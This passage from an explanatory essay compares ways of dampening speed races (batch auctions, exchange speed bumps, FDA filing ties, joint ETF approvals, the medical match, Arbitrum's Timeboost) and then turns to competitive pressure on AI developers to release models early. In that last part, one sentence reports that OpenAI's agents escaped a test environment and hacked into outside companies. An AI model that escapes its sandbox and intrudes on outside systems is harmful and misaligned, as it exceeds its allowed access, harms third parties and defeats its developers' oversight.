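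However, traders could peg an order, which means telling the exchange to take its price from the continuous market, usually the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. Some respondents told ESMA that 99.9% of orders were pegged and that 80% traded at the midpoint. ESMA did not measure those figures itself, but because of them it doubted that the auctions, as they then worked, were forming prices at all. All the auction systems also kept their prices within the best bid and offer elsewhere.

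An auction like this may be a pleasant place to trade, but it depends on a continuous order book where the speed race goes on as before, so it is poor evidence about what would happen if a whole market switched to batches.

Laboratory experiments come closer to a direct test of the short auction. In *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading*, Aldrich and López Vargas (2020) had participants trade under both designs and let them pay for a faster connection. Under batch auctions, participants sniped less, spent less on speed and traded more cheaply. No pandemic or sales tax confounded the results, but the participants were not trading firms with years to look for loopholes.

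### What waiting does to prices

The main objection to batch auctions is that they slow price discovery, the process by which trading brings new information into prices. In a continuous order book, other people can learn from the price of every trade. In a batch market, news that breaks just after an auction can't affect a traded price until the next one. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* concludes that, as a general replacement for continuous trading, batch auctions exchange the harm of the speed race for the harm of slower price discovery.

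How serious this is depends on the interval between auctions. In *What Is the Optimal Trading Frequency in Financial Markets?*, Du and Zhu (2017) modelled how often a market should hold auctions. According to the summary in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, auctions should be as frequent as the news when news comes on a schedule, and far more frequent when it comes at random, so that traders can respond promptly.

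Most news that moves prices is unscheduled, so Du and Zhu's result counts against slow auctions. But in the example, news arrives 250 times an hour. At that rate, Taiwan's five-second auctions would have run about three times for each piece of news, and auctions every 100 milliseconds would run 144 times. If the example's invented figures are anywhere near realistic, the result is a good argument against Taiwan's old design but a weak one against Budish's.

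The Taiwanese evidence fits this reading fairly well. Smaller companies' share prices became more accurate when the five-second auctions ended, so the auctions had probably made them less accurate. For the largest companies, Indriawan and colleagues found that one of their four main measures of accuracy improved and the other three did not change significantly.

Proponents also question how much information the speed race contributes. Budish argues that public news should get into prices for free, because market makers who see the futures price jump will change their own quotes without needing to be sniped first. Jagannathan (2022) took the orders from a continuous market and matched them in batches one second apart, which produced nearly the same trades and prices. With batches one minute apart, price crashes were significantly less severe. These results are reassuring about how batching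 handles a given set of orders, but traders would surely send different orders if the rules changed.

Even if prices stay accurate, batch auctions make people wait. An urgent trader waits half an interval on average, which is one reason a simulation in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* ranks batch auctions well below continuous exchanges. The size of that penalty also depends heavily on the interval. With a 100-millisecond interval, the average wait is 50 milliseconds, which is trivial for a pension fund.

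A designer therefore has to choose between an interval so short that the race survives and one so long that waiting becomes expensive. A rough formula shows how the choice depends on the lead. Suppose sniping by the fastest firm costs *P* × *d*/*L* an hour, and waiting costs *k* × *L*, so that doubling the interval doubles the cost of waiting. The total is lowest when

*L* = √(*P* × *d*/*k*).

If the lead becomes 100 times longer, the best interval becomes only 10 times longer. But the total harm from waiting and sniping at that interval also becomes 10 times greater, because both increase.

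## Speed bumps: why the design of a delay matters

A speed bump is a deliberate delay that an exchange puts on incoming orders. Like a batch auction, it makes traders wait, but the exchange still handles the orders one at a time afterwards. A speed bump may therefore do nothing about the race, depending on which orders it delays.

A *symmetric* speed bump delays every order by the same amount. IEX, the American exchange in Michael Lewis's book *Flash Boys*, delays all orders by 350 microseconds. An *asymmetric* speed bump delays some kinds of order and exempts others. Eurex, a German exchange, imposes a delay of 1 or 3 milliseconds on orders that would trade against an existing quote, but lets market makers change or cancel their quotes at once. The delay began in June 2019 with options on French and German shares, and has covered all of Eurex's share and index options since February 2022.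 A *randomised* speed bump imposes a delay of random length. TSX Alpha, an exchange in Toronto, introduced one of 1 to 3 milliseconds in September 2015. The delay applied only to orders that would trade at once, so it was asymmetric as well as randomised.

### The same delay for everyone

Suppose two traders' messages take *x*₁ and *x*₂ to reach the exchange, which then adds a delay of *D* to both. The first trader wins if

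*x*₁ + *D* < *x*₂ + *D*,

and subtracting *D* from both sides leaves

*x*₁ < *x*₂.

That is also the condition for winning when there is no delay. The same trader wins the same prize, so being faster is worth as much as before. In the earlier race between a market maker and four snipers, all five messages would arrive 350 microseconds later. The market maker would still lose four times in five, and the firms would still spend $2,000 an hour on speed. A longer delay wouldn't help either, because *D* cancels out whatever its size.

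The same algebra applies if every AI developer has to wait the same length of time, though developers could at least use the time for testing, whereas stock traders have no use for an extra 350 microseconds. IEX's delay has an effect only because the exchange itself uses the time.

### What IEX does with 350 microseconds

The delay at IEX comes from a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable. Every trader's messages pass through the coil, including market makers' cancellations, but price data from other exchanges bypass it. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Citadel Securities LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (D.C. Cir. 2022), a program at IEX uses these data to predict when the best price across all American exchanges is about to change. If it predicts a change, then for the next two milliseconds IEX reprices the orders whose owners have asked for this protection, usually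 lowering offers to buy by a cent and raising offers to sell by a cent.

The coil's length makes sense given the distances between the exchanges. Information takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between their data centres in New Jersey, according to the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). An order takes 350 microseconds to pass through the coil, so even a sniper with an instantaneous connection would reach IEX's computer just after the news did.

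Traders still arrive in the same order, but IEX gets ahead of all of them and uses its lead to protect people who may be quite slow. How well this protects them depends on how accurate the prediction is. A one-cent change would help little against the eight-cent jump in the earlier example, but it is enough when a price is moving from $10.00 to $10.01, the example IEX gave the D.C. Circuit.

### Letting cancellations through

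An asymmetric speed bump gives the head start to market makers instead. *Asymmetric speed bumps* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2019) describes an exchange that delays every order except cancellations. When news breaks, a market maker can cancel its old quote before snipers' delayed orders can trade against it.

Let *d* be the time by which a sniper's message beats the market maker's cancellation. The sniper now wins only if

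*d* > *D*.

In a batch auction with a 2-millisecond interval, a lead of 1 millisecond still matters for half of all news. With an asymmetric delay of 2 milliseconds, the same lead gives no advantage over a market maker who cancels. A fairly short delay can therefore protect market makers as well as a much longer batch interval, at least if they are watching the news.

Cboe, a large exchange operator, chose a delay for its EDGA stock exchange in this way. News from Chicago takes about 7.75 milliseconds to reach New Jersey by ordinary fibre and 4.005 milliseconds by the fastest microwave link. A sniper using the microwave link gets the news 3.745 milliseconds before a market maker using fibre, so Cboe proposed to hold incoming trades for up to 4 milliseconds.

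Unlike a batch auction, this delay helps only those who try to cancel. If the market maker's computer has crashed, the first sniper in the queue still gets all the shares at the old price, whereas in a batch auction the snipers would bid the price up. This may matter quite a lot, because the London races that Aquilina and colleagues studied averaged only 0.4 attempts to cancel. More people might try if they had a realistic chance of succeeding, but the London data can't show whether they would.

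Market makers can also use the delay to avoid customers who aren't sniping. Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 300 shares and sends an order for 100 to each of three exchanges, one of which has a 4-millisecond delay. The first two orders trade immediately. While the third is waiting, the market maker on the slow exchange sees those trades, guesses that more buying is on the way, and withdraws its offer, a practice traders call *quote fading*.

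Baldauf and Mollner are not very worried about quote fading. In their model, market makers who can withdraw in time lose less to well-informed investors, so they quote narrower spreads. But research also becomes less profitable, so investors do less of it and prices contain less information. They see this as a trade-off between narrow spreads and informative prices, whereas they consider sniping pure waste because snipers take profits from research that somebody else did. They answer the complaint that asymmetric delays are unfair by pointing out that the delay depends on the type of order, not on who sends it. They also expect competition to make market makers pass some or all of the benefit on to other traders. That may be true on average, but a pension fund that repeatedly fails to get the last hundred shares it wants would still have reason to complain.

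### What happens when the delay is random

*Finding – and Fixing – Flaws in Financial Market Microstructure* (Mannix, 2016), submitted while regulators were considering IEX, recommended short random delays that traders could choose to use. ParFX, a currency market, already had them. Mannix wanted news to spread slightly faster than orders execute, so that most people would have the same information when they traded.

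Random delays remove most of the advantage of a very small lead. Suppose the exchange gives each of two snipers a separate delay, with every length from 1 to 3 milliseconds equally likely. A sniper who is 5 microseconds faster would win every race without the delays. With them, that sniper wins about 50.25% of the time, so it has little reason to buy a faster cable.

Aoyagi (2019), in *Speed Choice by High-Frequency Traders with Speed Bumps*, reached the less encouraging conclusion that a random delay can increase both spending on speed and market makers' losses to faster traders. Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, summarise his argument and make a similar one, that a trader has more reason to be fast if rivals might happen to get longer delays.

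Randomness can have this effect even with a single sniper. Suppose the sniper is 2 milliseconds ahead of the market maker. Without a speed bump, the sniper wins every race and gains nothing from being faster. Now suppose the speed bump delays the sniper by a random 1 to 3 milliseconds but lets the market maker's cancellations through at once. The sniper wins whenever the delay is shorter than 2 milliseconds, which is half the time. Each further tenth of a millisecond of speed wins another 5% of races, which is worth $100 an hour if the whole prize is worth $2,000 an hour, as in the earlier example. A fixed delay of 3 milliseconds would have stopped this sniper from winning any races.

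So Mannix and Aoyagi can both be right. A random delay reduces the value of a lead that is tiny compared with the range of possible delays, but it can make extra speed more valuable to a firm whose lead is about as long as the delay.

### Fifty-six students race a computer

Trading firms don't publish what they spend on speed, and that spending depends on many things besides speed bumps. Khapko and Zoican therefore set up a small market in a laboratory. In September 2019, 56 management undergraduates at the University of Toronto played 32 rounds each, the first four for practice. They played in 16 groups of three and two groups of four.

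At the start of each round, a computer "mistakenly" offered a free asset worth 100 units of play money, or 50 Canadian dollars. The first student whose order arrived got the asset, unless the computer cancelled the offer first, which took five seconds on average. Before the race, every student received 10 or 20 units to keep or spend on speed. An order took an average of five seconds if the student spent nothing. Spending everything cut the average to 2, 1.25 or 0.5 seconds, depending on the group. The students were paid in gift cards for one round chosen at random, so they had a reason to take every round seriously.

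The exchange's delay averaged one, three or five seconds. In some rounds it applied to everyone and in others only to the students. Some delays were fixed, while others varied at random by up to half their average length. Without any delay, students spent 75.0% of their money on speed. The averages with a delay were:

| Who had to wait | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|
| Students and computer | 75.1% | 71.1% |
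| Students only | 60.3% | 58.7% |

When everybody had to wait, students spent about as much as they did with no delay, as the algebra predicts. (The small drop with random delays was not statistically significant.) When only the students had to wait, they spent about 20% less. Making a fixed, students-only delay two seconds longer cut spending by a further 8%.

Khapko and Zoican also predicted that students would spend more when everyone faced a random delay, and more still when that delay was longer. They found no sign of either effect. This isn't strong evidence against Aoyagi, because the formula behind their prediction seems to be wrong. When contestants are equally fast, it makes each one more likely to win as the delay gets longer, which is impossible in a race that only one can win.

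The design is supposed to stop sniping, but the cut was only 20%. Khapko and Zoican point out that the students were racing one another as well as the computer, so they still had a reason to be fast. The cut was probably also limited because the delay often failed to protect the computer. With a fixed delay of one second, the computer cancelled before any student's order could arrive only about 18% of the time, and with five seconds, only 63% of the time. A real exchange can make its delay longer than the fastest sniper's lead, as Cboe tried to do, so the effect on sniping might be considerably larger there.

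On the other hand, professional firms would look harder than students for ways around the rule. Only a quarter of the students had traded before, and they had at most one afternoon to learn. The experiment is good evidence that a symmetric delay doesn't change the race and an asymmetric one slows it, but I wouldn't assume the 20% figure holds on a real exchange.

### Mixed results from Toronto and New York

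Field studies mostly measure spreads and completed trades, since researchers can't see what firms spend on speed. Their findings on TSX Alpha differ. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf (2017) found that trading in Canadian shares became harder after the speed bump was introduced. Anderson and colleagues (2018), in a Bank of Canada working paper, found no effect on the market as a whole. They also found that frequent users of TSX Alpha got more of their orders filled, and in larger sizes.

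One reason for the disagreement is that TSX Alpha introduced new fees and minimum order sizes along with the delay. Greenwich Associates, a research firm, therefore considers it impossible to isolate the effect of the delay.

The studies also looked at different things, and a market-wide average can stay the same while some traders gain and others lose. The losers at TSX Alpha were probably investors who, like the pension fund above, spread a large order over several exchanges. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGA Exchange, Inc.; Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change* (2020) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that quote fading rose by 46% on average. Traders also told Ontario's securities regulator that they were completing fewer multi-exchange orders. Cboe replied that ordinary investors could still get their orders filled if their brokers adjusted to the delay.

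The evidence on IEX looks more favorable. Khapko and Zoican report that Hu (2019) found that spreads narrowed and market makers' risk of losing to better-informed traders fell when IEX became a full stock exchange in 2016. But IEX had been delaying orders since 2013, when it was a private trading venue, so Hu's comparison captures the effect of IEX's new legal status more than the effect of the delay. The two designs also differ enough that one could help while the other does harm. At TSX Alpha, market makers can withdraw quotes while other people's orders wait, but at IEX their cancellations are delayed too.

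### What American regulators allowed

The SEC, which regulates American stock exchanges, approved IEX in 2016 because it believed this would "promote competition and innovation", as Zhu (2022) recounts. It warned that it would look more closely at any delay that applied only to some traders or some orders. American law lets an exchange treat traders differently but not unfairly, and the exchange has to show that its rule is not unfair.

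Cboe failed the test in February 2020. Its opponents included the trading firm Citadel Securities and the fund manager BlackRock, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities, BlackRock Win Battle Over Stock Speed Bump*. Cboe argued, correctly, that a "truly symmetric delay would do nothing to protect investors' orders", but the SEC wanted evidence that this particular asymmetric delay suited the problem. Cboe had supplied charts for six securities without explaining why it chose them, and had not estimated how much of EDGA's trading involved sniping. It had based the 4 milliseconds on the distance to Chicago, yet proposed to delay trades in every share, including those with no related futures there. The delay would also have given market makers 4 milliseconds to react to trades at other exchanges in New Jersey, where a sniper's lead is presumably much shorter. It would not have required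 market makers to provide anything in return, such as better quotes.

Later that year, the SEC allowed IEX to extend its protection from certain hidden orders to publicly displayed ones, through an order type called D-Limit. Citadel Securities sued, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for the SEC in July 2022. The court found that IEX's plan differed from Cboe's in three ways. IEX's delay was about an eleventh as long, it applied to both sides of a trade, and the exchange would reprice orders automatically during a tiny part of the day, whereas Cboe would have let market makers change their quotes by hand all day.

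IEX also had better evidence. Its prediction program was on for an average of 1.64 seconds a day, or 0.007% of the trading day, but 24% of the trading in displayed orders took place in that time. Citadel Securities objected that large investors buying on several exchanges at once could cause such bursts. The court thought that only luck or extremely fast technology could explain so many trades in such short windows, and noted that brokers can send their orders to IEX slightly early so that they reach every exchange together. The 24% figure is strong evidence that trades cluster around price changes, but weaker evidence about how many of those trades are sniping, because a large investor's own purchases can set off the program.

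In September 2025, the SEC approved a version for options, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld that decision in May 2026. This time IEX had no trading data because its options exchange wasn't running yet, so the court accepted comments from five market makers instead. One reported spending at least $10 million a year to reduce its losses to snipers, and another had left the business because of the cost of keeping up. The court also repeated the estimate that investors lose $5 billion to sniping each year, but left out the wide range that Aquilina and colleagues had given with it.

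Both courts deferred to the SEC on technical questions. They had to decide whether the SEC's reasoning was reasonable, which is much easier to show than that IEX's delay makes markets work better.

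## Tie rules for drugs, funds and job offers

Companies also race to launch products and employers race to hire people, and the winner may lead by hours, days or years. These races resemble AI releases more than stock orders do, because hurrying can mean launching an unfinished product or hiring someone unproven.

### Camping outside the drug regulator

A generic drug is a cheaper copy of a brand-name one. An American company that wants to sell a copy before the brand's patents run out can apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and argue that a patent is invalid or that the copy doesn't infringe it. A 1984 law rewarded the first challenger with 180 days during which the FDA could not approve a later challenger's copy of the same drug (Lietzan and Post, *The Law of 180–Day Exclusivity*, 2016). The price of a generic falls as more makers arrive, so six months as the only generic maker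 is very profitable.

For years this caused little rush, because the FDA gave the prize only to a company that had won a lawsuit brought by the patent's owner. Just three applicants qualified between 1984 and 1998. Then the courts struck down that requirement, and the prize went to whoever first filed a "substantially complete" application. More than 60 applications had earned it by mid-2003. According to the FDA's *180-Day Exclusivity When Multiple ANDAs Are Submitted on the Same Day* (2003), companies or their representatives had begun queuing outside an FDA building before filing day, and some camped there for more than three weeks. The property's owners, worried about safety and liability, eventually banned the queues.

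In July 2003, the FDA announced that everyone who filed on the first day would count as first and share the 180 days. An application that came by post that day now had the same standing as one from someone who had camped out to file. The FDA saw "no public health reason" to reward a company for filing minutes or seconds before another.

Suppose the 180 days are worth $60 million to a sole seller, but only $12 million each to three sellers who compete on price. Under the old rule, filing a minute before two rivals was worth $60 million. Under the new rule, that minute is worth nothing, though a company that files a day late still loses $12 million. Patients get lower prices sooner, but each company has somewhat less reason to challenge a patent, because it now expects $12 million instead of a one-in-three chance of $60 million, which is worth $20 million on average.

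The tie rule probably had little effect on when companies filed, because the law often sets the earliest date. Many new drugs are protected from generic applications for five years, but a company that challenges a patent can file after four, so everyone knows the first possible day well in advance. That day is harder to predict when the brand's owner obtains a new patent, which it has 30 days to report to the FDA. Challengers often aimed for the thirtieth day, and one that guessed wrong could still lose the entire reward for filing first.

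The effect on the quality of applications is less clear. A company that is nearly ready still has a strong reason to file an application that is just complete enough on the first day. But the FDA approves each copy only when it is ready, so a hasty application doesn't put an unchecked drug on the market. The 180 days also start for all the first-day filers as soon as one of them begins selling (or wins the patent case), so a company that is still correcting its application loses some of that time. When Congress overhauled the scheme later that year, it kept the first-day tie but added that an applicant generally forfeits its share if it hasn't won tentative approval within 30 months.

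The tie rule determined only who would share the prize. Each drug still had to pass a separate review before it could be sold, and without that review the rule would have ended the camping without improving safety.

### Eleven Bitcoin funds on one day

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is an investment fund whose shares trade on a stock exchange. New kinds of fund have often needed the SEC's approval, and fund companies say the agency used to approve competing applications in the order it received them. Being first can be very valuable because investors like funds that are easy to trade, and a fund is easiest to trade when many people already own it. The first American fund to hold Bitcoin futures reached $1 billion within days. A rival that launched a few days later had $30 million in 2023, according to Blockworks' *Grayscale to SEC*.

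That year, several companies were waiting to launch funds that would hold Bitcoin itself. Kitco News' *Grayscale asks the SEC to approve all spot BTC ETF applications simultaneously* (2023) reported that Grayscale, one of these companies, wanted the funds approved together so that nobody would get a "prejudicial first-mover advantage". Matthew Sigel, head of digital assets research at the fund company VanEck, told the SEC to "stop picking winners". On January 10, 2024, the SEC approved 11 funds at once.

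VanEck was then first in line for a fund holding ether, another cryptocurrency, and Sigel now wanted the SEC to "respect the queue" (Blockworks, *SEC should let VanEck launch its ether ETF first, firm exec says*). In June 2025, VanEck, 21Shares and Canary Capital formally asked the agency to go back to approving funds in order of filing. They argued that the joint launches had unfairly favoured big issuers (Day, 2025, *VanEck, 21Shares Ask SEC to Reinstate First-to-File Approval*).

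VanEck's view of ties seems to have depended on its place in the queue, but its complaint has some merit. Nate Geraci, a fund industry commentator, said in Markets Media that the SEC had in effect told large issuers to copy small ones' filings and wait for a joint approval. A firm that does the early work of persuading a regulator gets no reward for it if every firm launches on the same day.

The launch was a tie, but the funds fared very differently afterwards. By early March 2024, BlackRock and Fidelity had attracted 79% of the money going into the nine newly created funds, according to Fortune (2024). Blockworks' *Another bitcoin ETF just joined the $1B assets club* reported that early that year BlackRock's fund held about $6 billion, Fidelity's about $4.3 billion, and the Ark and 21Shares fund about $1.4 billion. Grayscale's fund was still the largest, with $23.8 billion, because it had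 been converted from an existing trust, but investors were leaving it. By November 2025, BlackRock's fund had grown to $66.3 billion and Fidelity's to $17.2 billion, according to Morningstar's *Crypto ETFs Saw Record Withdrawals as Bitcoin Collapsed in November*.

BlackRock's fund grew from 1.4 times the size of Fidelity's to nearly four times, even though both started trading on the same day. Brand, fees and an enormous existing customer base are more likely explanations than timing. BlackRock might have won even if it had started later, so these figures don't show how much a small company lost by giving up first place. They do suggest that a tie removes only the advantage of being first, which suits companies with many other advantages. The SEC could impose the tie because none of the funds could start trading without its approval.

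### Hiring before anyone knows who is good

Hospitals and judges competed for students by making offers earlier and earlier, rather than by queuing at a filing office. *Jumping the Gun* (Roth and Xing, 1994) describes dozens of markets in which employers did this, usually when hiring students. A hospital that made offers a few weeks before its rivals could hire a good student who might otherwise have gone elsewhere, so the rivals made their offers earlier too. By 1944, American medical students were agreeing to hospital jobs about two years before they graduated. The hospitals had little idea how good these students would be, and the students hardly knew which kind of medicine they liked.

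Medical schools stopped this in 1945 by agreeing not to release transcripts or references until a common date. Hospitals could still make early offers, but they would have had to choose students without seeing these records.

The race then moved to the days after the common date. Suppose a hospital offers its last place to Anna, who is hoping to hear from a better hospital. She turns it down after ten days, when the hospital's next four choices have already accepted jobs elsewhere. The following year, the hospital demands an answer in two days. The schools at first asked hospitals to give students ten days. By 1949, hospitals were rejecting even twelve hours as too long, and students had to accept or refuse jobs without knowing what other offers they might get.

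In the early 1950s, a central matching scheme replaced the individual offers. Students rank hospitals, hospitals rank students, and everybody submits their lists by the same date. In today's version, a computer works through the lists as follows:

1. Each student applies to the first hospital on their list.
2. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to the number of places it has, and rejects the rest.
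3. Each rejected student applies to the next hospital on their list. A hospital can drop somebody it was keeping if it prefers a new applicant.
4. When no rejected student has anywhere left to apply, the provisional places become final.

Nobody has to answer an offer before seeing the alternatives, because the computer makes all the offers and refusals at once. The result is also *stable*, meaning no student and hospital would both rather have each other than what they got. If Anna prefers a hospital that didn't take her, that hospital has filled its places with people it prefers to Anna, so it has no reason to make a private deal with her after the match.

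An early deal can still tempt a nervous student, and matching schemes sometimes fail. The scheme for doctors training in gastroenterology collapsed in the late 1990s, and hospitals gradually went back to making earlier offers. Before the scheme restarted in 2006, the profession's main organisations agreed to let applicants who had accepted early offers change their minds and enter the match, as Niederle and Roth recount in *Market Culture* (2009). Hospitals could still make early offers, but they could no longer count on getting the doctors who accepted them.

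Federal judges had the same problem with law clerks, the young lawyers who assist them for a year or so. Judges were choosing clerks well before the students' final year, with only a few grades to go on. Several times in the 1980s and early 1990s, they tried to agree on an earliest date for offers, which in one attempt was noon on May 1, 1990. Each attempt broke down, and Roth and Xing's account suggests two main reasons.

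First, federal judges have their jobs for life, so nobody could punish one for calling a student in April. A judge who kept to the date while others cheated would find the best students gone. Second, the date didn't prevent the rush that followed it. Judges expected answers within minutes, and a judge whose first choice said no at 12:20 might find that the second choice had accepted another job at 12:10. So even a judge who expected everyone else to wait until noon had a reason to call at 11:30.

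The medical schools, by contrast, controlled the transcripts and references that hospitals needed, and the match later ended the rush of job offers. A release date backed only by AI developers' promises to one another would have neither protection.

### Selling the head start

Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of the Ethereum blockchain, did almost the opposite of declaring a tie. Its sequencer, the computer that orders transactions, used to take them first come, first served, so traders raced to profit from price differences between Arbitrum and large exchanges such as Binance. On April 17, 2025, Arbitrum began selling a head start to the highest bidder through a system called Timeboost.

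Each auction covered one minute. Bids were sealed, and the highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid, or a minimum price if no other bid reached it. For that minute, the sequencer handled the winner's transactions immediately and delayed everyone else's by 200 milliseconds. The auctions were meant to turn spending on equipment into revenue for Arbitrum and to reduce the large number of speculative transactions.

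The auction raised about $7.1 million in its first year, according to *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025). The paper also reports that three bidders won 99.74% of the auctions: the trading firms Wintermute and Selini Capital, and Kairos, a service that resold access to the fast lane one transaction at a time.

Estimates of how much of the lead's value Arbitrum collected vary widely. In *TimeBoost*, Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) valued each fast-lane trade at the Binance price five seconds later. On that measure, Wintermute and Selini gained about $1.07 million in August 2025 before paying Arbitrum $579,000, a little over half. Excluding losing trades, on the theory that they served some other purpose, lowers the share to about a quarter. Bidders were poor at predicting the next minute's value, though they were better at spotting busy periods.

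The competition between them then collapsed. In February 2026, Wintermute and Selini largely stopped bidding against each other and began buying access through Kairos. Suppose the next minute is worth $30 to one firm and $25 to the other. If both bid what it's worth to them, Arbitrum gets $25. If both buy from Kairos instead, Kairos may be the only serious bidder and pay a minimum price of, say, $3. The three firms then have $22 more to divide among themselves. Nobody has to agree on anything for this to happen, and Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution*, say that they observed no explicit agreement. They give these figures:

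| Period in 2026 | Minimum price (ETH) | Auctions with a bid | Won by Kairos | Typical price paid, as a share of the top bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1–12 | 0.001 | 17,065 | 1.4% | 62.7% |
| February 12–18 | 0.001 | 8,593 | 99.6% | 42.5% |
| February 18–25 | 0.0075 | 194 | 23.7% | n/a |
| February 25 – March 12 | 0.001 | 21,837 | 78.4% | 14.8% |

Arbitrum tried to fix the problem by raising the minimum price, but almost nobody bid that week, and it had to reverse the increase. The same two firms kept trading and made broadly similar profits before fees, so the resale seems to have moved money away from Arbitrum without making the fast lane much more useful.

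The evidence on wasteful transactions is mixed. Messias and Torres found that 13.83% of all Arbitrum transactions failed before Timeboost and 12.61% afterwards. They conclude that Timeboost didn't solve the problem, because about 30% of fast-lane transactions failed. The network-wide rate is a better measure of total waste than the fast-lane rate, and it fell slightly, although other things changed over the same period. Neither they nor Öz and colleagues measured what traders spent on faster equipment, which was much of the waste the auction was supposed to end.

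In June 2026, Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum and employs one of the researchers behind the two bidding studies, proposed scrapping Timeboost. In *Transition Arbitrum One ordering policy to Priority Gas Auctions* (2026), it blamed the cost of building tools that bid in advance for a whole minute. A trader who had given up replied that the real obstacle was Wintermute's capital, because a richer firm could make far more trades in the same minute and so could always afford to bid more. By then, Timeboost's revenue had fallen to about $2 million a year.

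Its replacement has run since September 23, 2026, according to Arbitrum's *Upgrade notice for ArbOS 61* (2026). The sequencer now collects transactions for 125 milliseconds and sorts them by the fee each sender offers, using arrival time only to break ties. This is much closer to a batch auction, so a lead of a millisecond should rarely matter.

An auction also gives the winner a lead over everyone else. This does little harm on a trading network, where the lead lasts a fifth of a second. If a developer or a government sold early access to a new AI model this way, the buyer would probably be the firm that stood to profit most from it, which might not be the firm best able to use the model safely.

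## Why competing developers release AI too early

AI developers and their staff have said that rivals pressure them, and economists have worked out when such pressure would make profit-seeking firms release too soon. This depends heavily on the reward for being first, which is much harder to measure for AI models than for stock trades.

### What developers say about their rivals

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

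Anthropic dropped that pledge on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it doesn't promise to do alone. Anthropic blamed a "collective action problem", arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

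But Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". It loosened the promise because it expected a race to make the promise harmful, which is weaker evidence than a company admitting it had skipped a test. In a post from the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons: it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the American government had shown little interest in safety rules, and some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. According to the company, the new policy contains promises it can keep and adds public risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 8.

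The same post contains a more direct sign of haste. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out how much its models help with dangerous biology, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This can happen even when developers don't skip any tests.

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international system for slowing AI development. The signatories said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped with the petition's wording.

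Companies sometimes hold back on their own. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, and Altman said that OpenAI paused model training after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies. Developers also have something to gain from describing the pressure as irresistible, because this supports the case for a rule that binds everybody, which would slow their rivals too. Their statements are therefore decent evidence that the pressure exists, but they don't reliably show how strong it is.

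### Two firms, two periods

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each have a new AI model and two periods in which to sell it. Each model is either safe or dangerous, and at first nobody knows which. If a firm releases its model in the first period, everybody finds out. A safe model earns a profit, while a dangerous one causes a catastrophe, after which the firm pays part of the cost and withdraws the model. The firm can instead spend the first period testing and release in the second. The test never fails a safe model, but it may pass a dangerous one.

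If one firm releases early and its model turns out to be safe, the firm keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives. Developers also build their models in similar ways, so a flaw in one may make a similar flaw in the other more likely.

Suppose the whole market is worth $100 million in profit per period, and a catastrophe costs the firms $450 million in liability. There is a 20% chance that both firms' models are dangerous, and otherwise both are safe. Testing takes the whole first period and always gives the right answer. A firm that releases alone in the first period has an 80% chance of earning $100 million and a 20% chance of paying $450 million, so skipping the test costs it $10 million on average. It may still skip the test to get a larger share of the market later. The table shows one firm's expected profit over both periods, in millions of dollars.

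| Share of the market the first firm keeps | Releases early alone | Both release early | Tests while its rival releases early | Both test first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 42 | 35 | 28 | 40 |
| 60% | 38 | 35 | 32 | 40 |
| 55% | 34 | 35 | 36 | 40 |

At 65%, each firm does better by releasing early, whatever the other does. If the rival tests, releasing early earns 42 instead of 40, and if the rival releases early, it earns 35 instead of 28. So both release early and make 35 each, though they would have made 40 each if both had tested. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. A promise to wait would not hold, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

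At 60%, a firm that expects its rival to test will also test, since testing yields 40 and releasing yields 38. If it expects its rival to release, it will release too, for 35 rather than 32. Both outcomes are stable, but firms stay in the worse one, where both release, only because each fears the other will release without testing. Each would wait if it were sure the other was waiting, so a common release date might work here with very little enforcement. At 55%, both firms test first whatever they expect of each other.

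Choi and colleagues' general condition for a perfect test is fairly simple. Let *E* be the expected loss from releasing alone without the test. Let *G* be the reward for being first, which is the chance that both models are safe, times the extra share of the market beyond one half, times the profit. (The two periods count equally here.) Then:

- if *G* > *E*, both firms release early;
- if *G* lies between *E*/2 and *E*, they release early only if each expects the other to;
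- if *G* < *E*/2, they test first.

When two firms release together, they split the market and therefore the expected loss, so each firm's share is *E*/2. In the example, *E* is $10 million, and *G* is $12 million, $8 million or $4 million.

Correlated risks make a race more likely. An early lead is valuable only if the rival's model is also safe, because otherwise the rival drops out. Both models are safe 80% of the time if their risks are fully correlated, but only 64% of the time if the risks are independent. Independence therefore reduces *G*, the value of an early lead, from $12 million to $9.6 million at a 65% market share, and only fear of missing out can then sustain the race.

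The firms race only if *E* is also fairly small. The first firm can't keep more than the whole market, so *G* is at most $40 million in this example. If the liability were more than $800 million instead of $450 million, *E* would be more than $80 million and both firms would test first, no matter how loyal their customers were.

### When each firm waits for the other

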